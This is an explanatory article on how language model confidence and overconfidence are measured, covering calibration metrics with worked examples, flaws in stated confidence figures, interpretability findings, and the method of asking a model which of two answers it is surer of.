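# Measuring overconfidence in language models by asking which of two questions they are surer of

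## Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

Confidence estimation is the practice of indicating how likely each of a language model's answers is to be correct. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer, or software that acts on it without human review, needs some other sign of when to distrust it. The usual method is to ask the model for a number, such as "90% sure". *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) instead proposed showing the model two questions with its own answers and asking which one it is more confident it answered correctly. Combining many such choices ranks the questions by confidence. Researchers have since used rankings of this kind to argue that models are overconfident, and judging that argument requires distinguishing several terms that people often use interchangeably in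 everyday speech.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Confidence is how likely the model considers an answer to be correct, whether or not it states a number. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it holds with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because any single answer is either right or wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is overall. Overconfidence, unless qualified, means that average confidence is higher than accuracy on the same questions.

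To measure calibration or overconfidence, a researcher needs a verdict on each answer and a confidence figure for it. The figure usually comes from one of three sources: token probabilities, self-consistency or stated confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer; in a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter "B" can be used directly. Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that agree, so if seven of ten are "Paris", confidence in "Paris" is 70%. Differently worded answers with the same meaning should count together, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) groups them with a second model that checks whether each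 answer implies the other. Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It requires no access to the model's internals, but the figures tend to be high. One model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*), so a finding of overconfidence based on one source may not hold for the others.

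### The measures, worked on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in the group | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +30 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap:

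overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Mean confidence is (4 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.76, and accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is 16 percentage points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to eleven models on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, a gap of nine points. This average combines opposite errors, since the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and mostly underconfident on science trivia.

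Expected calibration error (ECE) keeps such errors from cancelling, at least between groups. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the size of the gap in each group without its sign, and averages the results, weighting each group by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n(g) / N) × |accuracy(g) − mean confidence(g)|

The sum is over the groups g, where n(g) is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. For the ten answers, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20. This is larger than the overconfidence gap because the two answers at 40%, where the model was underconfident, lower the gap but raise the ECE. An underconfident model could also have an ECE of 0.20, since ECE ignores the sign of the differences, so Michael and colleagues report the signed gap as well.

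ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all ten answers into one group lowers it from 0.20 to 0.16. In a more extreme example from Wang and colleagues, two versions of a model both report 60% confidence on every answer, but one is right 50% of the time and the other 70%. Each version has an ECE of 0.10, yet pooling equal numbers of their answers gives an ECE of zero. Small groups also make ECE sensitive to chance. A perfectly calibrated model that gives four answers at 90% confidence will get exactly three right about 29% of the time, so the 15-point gap in the table's top row could easily be due to chance. Studies need hundreds of questions to reduce this noise.

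The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve comes from sliding a threshold down the confidence scale and plotting, at each point, the share of right answers at or above the threshold against the share of wrong ones. The area beneath it equals a probability that is easier to think about, namely the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

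AUROC = P(right answer higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Each of the three right answers at 90% outranks three wrong answers and ties with one, for 3.5 points. Each of the two right answers at 80% outranks one wrong answer and ties with two, for 2 points. The right answer at 40% ties with one wrong answer, for half a point. The total is 10.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 15, so the AUROC is 15/24 = 0.625.

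Random confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, and confidence that perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones has an AUROC of 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that in mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 when the model gave it before solving a problem and 0.791 when it gave it afterwards. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28% of them.

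Withholding doubtful answers is also the idea behind selective accuracy AUC, the main yardstick in the work on confidence comparisons. Let A(c) be the accuracy on the fraction c of answers with the highest confidence. The AUC is the average of A(c) over all fractions:

AUC = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

In the example, the accuracy A is 75% for the four most confident answers, 62.5% for the eight most confident and 60% for all ten. The AUC, which is the average of A over the ten possible cut-offs with ties broken at random, is about 0.68. Random confidence would give an AUC equal to the overall accuracy, 0.60. A perfect ordering on a large set of questions gives a × (1 − ln a), where a is the overall accuracy, or about 0.91 for a model that is right 60% of the time.

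Both limits move with accuracy, so a model can raise its AUC just by answering more questions correctly. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) gives an example from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-4 had a much higher AUC than Claude v1.3 (0.889 against 0.741), although its AUROC was lower (0.665 against 0.701). GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly and Claude 60%, and that gap outweighed Claude's slightly better discrimination. AUC is therefore a poor way to compare the self-knowledge of two models, though it is a fair way to compare two confidence methods on the same answers.

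### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang use this example to explain why they judge confidence comparisons by AUC rather than ECE.

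Suppose another model is also right half the time, and assigns 99% confidence to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Mean confidence is 98.5% and accuracy is 50%, so the overconfidence gap is 48.5 points. Someone who knew the pattern could catch every error by discarding answers below 99%, but anyone who took the figures at face value would expect only one or two errors in a hundred answers instead of fifty.

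AUROC cannot be used to tell whether a model is overconfident, however high it is, because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that raising all the figures by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Lowering them equally also leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 16 points from every figure in the ten-answer example changes the levels to 74%, 64% and 24% and removes the overconfidence gap, but the AUROC is still 0.625. The ECE drops only to 0.11 because confidence still differs from accuracy within the individual groups, so a model with no overall gap can still be miscalibrated.

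Psychologists made this distinction long before language models existed. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the overall level of confidence "bias" and the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's errors "sensitivity", and they warn that researchers often conflate them. A single overall self-rating, such as "how good is your memory from 1 to 10?", cannot separate the two, so each answer needs its own confidence judgement.

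Real models also show the split, though less starkly than the invented ones. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared sources of confidence on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. On 842 test questions, stated confidence, converted from verbal labels and recalibrated, had an ECE of 0.037. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE, 0.070, but twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032), a measure of how far accuracy varies between confidence groups. The models were right only 28% of the time, and stated confidence looked well calibrated largely because it clustered near that rate, much as a forecaster can look calibrated by giving the historical average every day. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found instead that, across several model families, confidence discriminated strongly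 between right and wrong answers while ECE remained high.

### Three senses of overconfidence

The word "overconfidence" is also ambiguous because psychologists have used it for three different things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts the earlier research accordingly. Overestimation is thinking one's performance was better than it was, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers typically test for it by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a true value, such as the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

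Someone can be overconfident in one of these three senses and underconfident in another on the same quiz. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe that they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the first two senses to language models. To test overplacement, they had models estimate performance in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models were more confident as the expert than as the layman, although their accuracy was about the same.

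In confidence comparisons, overconfidence means overestimation rather than overplacement, because both answers in a pair are the model's own and no other model or person is involved. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which applies the method to programming questions, defines overconfidence as a model's perceived performance minus its actual performance. When confidence is measured for single answers, overestimation is also overprecision, since being too sure that an answer is right means both overrating one's performance on that question and being too certain of one's belief. Moore and Healy call the two "one and the same" in studies of this design. Calculating overconfidence by subtraction requires perceived and actual performance to be on the same scale.

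## What goes wrong when a model states a number

Asking for a percentage works with any model and takes very little compute, but the figures are usually too high, and they cluster on so few values that many right and wrong answers share the same one. Lowering every figure by a suitable amount can correct the overconfidence but can't separate the tied answers, because two answers that both had 95% will still have the same figure afterwards.

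### Figures that are too high

If a model is overconfident on logic puzzles and underconfident on science trivia, the cause could be either the difficulty or the subject. For a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a set of questions meant to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives an American's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers can then compare that stated probability with the actual one, calculated from official US life tables.

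When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern, which people also show, the hard-easy effect. From the hardest to the easiest questions, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise. If confidence follows difficulty imperfectly, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The size of a model's overconfidence therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and a harder test will usually produce a larger gap.

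A comparison with people suggests that noise does not fully explain the models' overconfidence. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models newly generated reasoning problems that were unlikely to be in their training data. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 (GPT-3.5). Human participants were about as accurate as GPT-4o on a subset of the problems, and they thought they were right 70% of the time when they were right 66% of the time. The five models stated similar confidence despite large differences in accuracy, so the less accurate ones were more overconfident.

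Those models are now old, but some newer ones have the same problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the study's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Size seems to help more than recency. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model of each generation always had the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score in the study, behind the older 2.5 models.

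Research mathematics produces a much larger gap. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each one before attempting it. After the researchers removed problems that already had solutions or were badly posed, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine, or 10.3%. The design probably widens the gap, because selecting problems by the model's own estimates favors those whose difficulty it underestimates.

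Researchers can also detect excessive confidence without knowing the right answers, by checking whether a model's probabilities total more than 100%. Only one option in a four-option question is correct, so confidence in the options should total 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the options one at a time to six open-weight models and asked how confident each was that the option was correct. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the option appeared as the model's own answer, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence, and between 135% and 243% when the same option appeared in the user's message.

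Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the difference between the two versions ownership bias. When models gave their confidence as a percentage, they were on average 18 points more confident in an answer presented as their own, and GPT-5.2 was 11 points more confident. Ownership bias cannot explain the whole excess, since the totals exceeded 100% even when the answers were presented as the user's. Some of the excess comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, which left all six models worse calibrated than their base versions. The totals are also a poor measure of how far a model overrates the answers it would choose itself, because the researchers attributed all four options to the model, including ones it would have rejected.

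Debates allow a similar check. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue policy motions in 60 three-round debates. After each speech, both sides privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should average about 50%. Instead, average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides claimed a chance of at least 75%.

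That share covers only debates between different models. Across all 240 debates, including those between copies of the same model, it was 32.5%. It fell to zero when the prompt gave each side's chance of winning as exactly 50%, although average confidence still rose from 50% to 57% during those debates. The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, but the result doesn't depend on who won. A more serious limit is that estimating the chance of beating an opponent is a different task from judging whether a factual answer is correct.

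### Figures that are too coarse

Models, like people, tend to round their probabilities. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the LifeEval confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the share was 61.1%.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, examined the clustering more closely by asking six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. The single most common value was 90 for two Llama 4 models, 95 for GPT-5.2 and the larger Qwen3 model, and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Qwen3 model. These values were also too high. For example, GPT-5.2 was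 right on 85% of the questions where it stated 95.

Gemini stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions. There is therefore roughly a 47% chance that it stated 100 on both of two randomly picked questions. When that happens, a user who wants to check the more doubtful answer can't tell from the stated confidence which one it is.

Coarse figures can still be informative, and Dai and Wang report AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. But their value for Gemini, 0.79, is hard to reconcile with their other results. Of the answers Gemini scored at 100, 79% were right, compared with 78% of all its answers, so a score of 100 barely helped predict whether an answer was right. If both percentages came from the same set of answers, the AUROC could not exceed about 0.6.

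Changing the scale helped a little. Every model did better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. The measure was how much of the information behind a model's answers also reaches its confidence, where 1 is ideal. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On irregular scales such as 0 to 73, the models still tended to give round numbers. Both results suggest that the models' choice of numbers depends partly on something other than what the numbers mean on the scale.

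*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence ranked cases surprisingly well but took too few distinct values to set thresholds precisely. For example, someone who wants to accept the most confident 70% of decisions may find that one cut-off accepts 50% and the next accepts 90%.

Models may also express doubt less well in numbers than in words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B 300 puzzles whose premises left the answer open. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. Depending on the version, the model could express doubt by writing "might" instead of "is", by replying "I don't know", or by giving a score below 5 on a five-point confidence scale. It was wrongly certain in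 14% of cases when it could write "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it used the scale.

The scale did worst even though a score as high as 4 counted as doubt. The design may have contributed, because in the numeric version the model gave a score without first writing an answer, so a 5 could mean that it was sure the question had no definite answer. The result comes from a single model with its reasoning mode switched off.

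### Where stated confidence does better

The same mathematical forecasts were far off in level but still useful for choosing problems. Khaitan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four (23.5%) of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, but only five (7.1%) of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the conjectures that had the highest forecasts, while ignoring the percentages themselves.

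Reasoning models also give more graded figures. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models stated 53.5% on average when the actual probability was 54.2%, while the six chat models stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Part of this advantage may come from memory, since more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of recalling the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still stated 53.1% when the actual probability was 54.5%.

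Another remedy is to ask for confidence before the model answers. Xu and colleagues call this answer-free confidence estimation. They show a model ten questions and ask how many it can answer correctly, then get the answers with a separate prompt. They compared this with asking for confidence alongside each answer, and with a quiz format, where the model answers ten questions and then estimates its score. The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, over nine sets of science questions.

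| Model | Confidence with each answer | Answer ten, then estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The quiz format is the more informative comparison because the model also gives a score out of ten, and the main difference is that it answers first. Leaving out the answers lowered ECE for all three models. Xu and colleagues claim a 58% reduction for GPT-4o, but that figure relies on averages that their table lists under the wrong model. The nine results for GPT-4o give a reduction of 43%.

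The gains are largest on hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 with ordinary stated confidence to 16.1. On easy questions the method often makes calibration worse. For Llama 3 on college biology, where the model was right 90% of the time, ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1. The method seems to lower confidence on all questions, which helps only where confidence was too high.

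Asking for a forecast before the model answers has two further drawbacks. A predicted score out of ten covers the whole group of questions, so it cannot show which answer to distrust. A model that has not yet tried a problem may also know little about its chances of solving it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before solving mathematics problems predicted its success no better than chance. The forecasts for the open conjectures, also made before any attempt, were 51 points too high.

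### How the number is produced

A bad confidence figure could mean that the model has no good information about whether its answer is right, or that it has the information but reports it badly. Asking for a confidence comparison instead can improve the reporting but cannot supply missing information. Researchers have begun to investigate which explanation is right by studying activations, the values that each layer of a model computes for every token. They can read these activations, change them and watch what happens to the stated confidence.

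Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, works out its confidence when someone asks for it or earlier. They found information about its confidence at the line break directly after the answer, before any request for confidence. Replacing the activations there with those from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, and using those from a high-confidence question raised it, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Little changed when the researchers stopped the model from attending to the question and answer as it reported its confidence. Gemma evidently forms an assessment as soon as it has answered and retrieves it later.

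This assessment reflects more than the probability of the words in the answer. The activations after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a combination of six token-probability measures. But stated confidence was slightly worse at predicting whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. As the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests, this may be because a model can be strongly committed to a wrong answer.

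Other work points to a fault in the reporting itself. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied wrong answers to factual questions from two 3-billion-parameter models. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and selected the cases in which confidence fell sharply when it should have risen. They traced the change through the network and found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that raised the stated number. Largely the same components did this on different sets of questions.

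Weakening the effect of ten of these components reduced ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the reported number does not match the model's factual uncertainty, because the components respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. The drop in ECE is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because lowering all the stated confidences towards a low accuracy rate reduces ECE even if they separate correct answers from wrong ones no better than before.

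Mazzaccara and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B expresses certainty by default and that expressing doubt depends on a small set of internal features. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain replies when the model expressed its certainty in words, 30 of 82 when it could say "I don't know", and one of 241 when it used a five-point scale. On that scale, the model already gave the score of 5 a probability of about 95%, and the change that turned "is" into "might" hardly affected that probability.

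Several studies have also found information about correctness inside models that their stated confidence barely reflects. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on images degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when accuracy fell to 22%. In most conditions, stated confidence was about as good as chance for detecting errors, while internal confidence from the same predictions had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99.

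*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results for text models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, where simple classifiers trained on the activations reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence performs near chance. It also cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that models represent calibration and stated confidence along unrelated directions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training can strengthen the link between a model's internal state and the number it states, rather than lowering all the numbers equally.

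Poor reporting is therefore part of the problem, at least in the small and medium-sized models whose internals researchers can examine. It is not the whole problem, because an internal signal with an AUROC of 0.6 or 0.8 also misses many errors. A confidence comparison requires no number, so a habit of writing "95" cannot affect it directly, and any inflation that raises confidence in both answers equally cancels out. The comparison might therefore reveal differences in confidence that the stated figures hide. But the model's choice between two questions is also a report, and it may have its own biases.

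## The comparison question

To collect confidence comparisons, Shrivastava and colleagues first have the model answer every question in a set (in their experiments, 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice tests). They then pair each question with others drawn at random from the same set and show the model both questions along with its answers. They begin the prompt with "Here are two questions and your answers to those questions" and then ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The model must reply "I am more confident that I correctly answered question", followed by its choice.

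With 15 comparisons per question, a set of 250 questions requires 3,750 comparisons, far fewer than the 31,125 possible pairs. Each choice later becomes one arrow in a graph.

### Why a choice might be more reliable than a number

A model may have had little training in distinguishing 85% confidence from 90%. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that it may still be able to tell which of two answers it trusts more, because the second question gives it something to compare the first with. They point out that people who rate chatbot responses for training usually pick the better of two instead of scoring each one.

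The argument can be made more exact by separating a model's confidence from the way it reports it. Suppose the model has an inner confidence c in each answer and, when someone asks for a number, it reports f(c). The reporting scale f may be badly distorted, but as long as it is strictly increasing, it preserves order:

c(A) > c(B) exactly when f(c(A)) > f(c(B))

For example, a model with inner confidences of 50%, 70% and 90% in three answers might report 85%, 92% and 97%. All three numbers are too high, but their order is correct. When asked which of two answers it is surer of, the model would therefore make the same choices as one that reported 50%, 70% and 90%.

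Real reporting scales also have flat stretches, where a model writes the same number, such as "95", for a wide range of confidence. A comparison can recover the order of these tied answers only if the model compares its confidence in each before converting it to a number. If it silently rates both answers at 95 and then compares the ratings, the tie remains. The argument also assumes that any distortion affecting the choice is the same for both questions. A model that overrates its law answers by 20 points but doesn't overrate its chemistry answers might choose a law answer it holds with 65% confidence over a chemistry answer it holds with 75%.

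Work on rating texts supports part of this argument. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five open-weight models judge political texts for qualities such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. Choosing between two texts gave better measurements than scoring each from 1 to 9, because the scores bunched on a few values. But averaging the nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, worked as well as the comparisons or better. The token probabilities therefore contained much of the information missing from the written scores. Comparisons are most useful when those probabilities are unavailable, as with many commercial models.

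### The same method in the study of perception

Psychologists developed a similar procedure for people, called confidence forced choice. A person makes two perceptual decisions, such as which way each of two faint patterns tilts, then picks the decision more likely to be correct (*Consciousness Under the Spotlight*). On a rating scale, a cautious person and a bold one may give different ratings to the same feeling of certainty. Forced choice avoids this problem because it needs no arbitrary mapping from internal confidence to an external scale (*Confidence in incomplete visual search*).

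Comparing confidence in two answers involves more noise than giving one answer. Peters and Lau (2015) measured the effect in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, where participants judged the tilt of striped patches shown briefly between masking patterns. Each trial had two intervals, one of which contained no patch, so any answer about it was a guess. When people judged the tilt of the real patch correctly 75% of the time, they picked that interval as the more confident one only about 69% of the time. A simulated observer that made ideal use of the available information showed a similar gap, because judging one tilt involves noise from one interval, whereas comparing confidence involves noise from both. The same applies to language models. If a model's confidence estimates for two answers have independent noise, each with standard deviation σ, the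 difference between them has noise of √2 × σ, or about 41% more. A single choice is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need many choices for each question.

Forced choice also leaves some biases in place. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* used after-effects and expectations to distort what people saw, and found that their confidence followed what they reported seeing instead of the actual stimulus. A language model could likewise choose a firmly held misconception over a correct answer it was less sure of. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* matched people's perceptual decisions across two conditions and found that their confidence choices still favoured evidence that fitted their expectations.

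Psychologists can build pairs of stimuli that differ in a single feature, but two exam questions differ in subject, length and wording, any of which might sway a model. Peters and Lau also had to rule out that people were just picking the interval in which they had noticed something. They found that people picked the real patch more often as the task got easier if they had judged its tilt correctly, but only about half the time if they had judged it wrongly. A language model might similarly pick the question that looks easier, whatever answer it gave.

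### Does an inner confidence govern the choice?

The argument from reporting scales assumes that a model has a confidence in each answer and uses it to choose. The most direct evidence for this comes from a different choice, whether to answer at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and calculated its confidence from token probabilities. They then asked the questions again with the option to decline. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted when it would decline, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of any other factor they tested, including question difficulty.

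To test whether confidence causes such decisions, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference between its activations in 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, and added or subtracted that difference while the model processed 500 other questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than the large swing suggests, because the researchers had sorted the cases by how much more probability Gemma gave to its best answer than to declining. The difference in activations would therefore probably affect declining even if it represented something other than confidence.

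The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that inner confidence is a single quantity. Across the four models studied, stated confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with confidence from token probabilities, and each helped predict whether a model would decline to answer even when the other was known. Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence, and these portions were largely separate. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. If so, asking a model to compare two questions may draw on a different part of that state than asking it for a percentage. The model could then rank its answers differently in the two formats even if it converted its confidence into percentages perfectly.

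Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, examined whether the two formats draw on a shared confidence by training GPT-4.1-mini on one and testing it on the other. The training targets came from the model's self-consistency. In the comparison format, for example, the model learned to pick the question on which its sampled answers agreed more. The table shows the results on medical questions not used in training.

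| Training | AUROC of stated confidence | Comparisons that match self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 67% |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 67% |
| Comparisons | 0.69 | 75% |

Each kind of training improved only its own format, except that training on stated confidence also made the model more likely to pick the medical question it had answered correctly (74% of the time instead of 66%). Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as distinct routines. But both tasks could still draw on the same inner confidence, because training might improve only how the model turns that confidence into a number or a choice. Training on both formats together improved comparisons further for GPT-4.1-mini but not for Llama 3.1 70B.

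It is therefore reasonable to think that models have something like confidence and act on it. It is much less certain that they use the same confidence when stating a number as when comparing two questions.

### Variations on the prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt on GPT-4o. The table gives the selective accuracy AUC, averaged over the 14 tests, with ordinary stated confidence for reference.

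| Request to GPT-4o | Own answers visible | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question you are more confident about | Yes | 87.2% |
| Choose, and give reasons | Yes | 86.8% |
| Answer, and state confidence from 0 to 1 | Yes | 84.0% |
| Choose the more difficult question | No | 81.9% |

Hiding the answers lowered the score by 5.3 points. This loss is more serious than it looks, because a random ordering would already score as high as GPT-4o's overall accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that a model judges its confidence much better when it can see what it answered. However, they also changed the question when they hid the answers. They describe the new version as asking which question is harder for the model to answer correctly, but the prompt reads "Which question is more difficult?" and does not specify for whom. Some of the loss may come from this change in wording. To separate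 the two effects, researchers would have to ask about confidence without showing the answers, and about difficulty while showing them.

Showing a model its own answers could distort its choice between the two questions, because of the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. This would happen if the bias raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones.

Asking for reasons lowered the AUC by 0.4 points, which is too small a change to mean much without a margin of error. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the reasoning did harm when GPT-4o invented evidence and became confident in both answers. But the reply format put the choice first, followed by "because" and the reasons, so the reasons could not affect a choice the model had already written. The experiment mainly shows that asking for a justification doesn't help, and leaves open whether reasoning before the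 choice would.

The timing of the comparison can vary too. Steyvers and colleagues have the model choose first and then answer both questions in the same reply. In people, Peters and Lau found little difference between choosing before and after reporting the tilts, although only three of their nine participants have results for both versions. Timing probably matters more for language models, at least on multi-step problems, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in mathematics suggest.

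### Difficulty and confidence

These prompts can lead a model to answer any of three different questions:

- Which question is harder for people?
- Which question is harder for this model?
- Which of these two answers is more likely to be right?

In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) show how far the first two can differ. They asked six open-weight models which of two medical licensing questions would be harder for the people taking the exam, and checked the judgments against real exam results. The rankings from the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, had correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 with actual difficulty on two exams. Xiong and colleagues also had 13 models take the exams. The best measures of how much trouble a model had with each question, such as a low probability for the correct option, had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.39 with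 difficulty for people. If a model is asked which question is "more difficult" and judges difficulty for people, its answer may therefore be a poor indication of its own errors.

The difference between a hard question and a doubtful answer is easier to overlook. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia correctly in nine samples out of ten, but this time it wrote "Sydney". It gets the date of an obscure treaty right half the time, and this time its date is correct. The question about Australia is easier for both people and the model, but the answer about the treaty is more likely to be right. A model that sees only the questions should choose Australia, but one that also sees its answers might notice the mistake.

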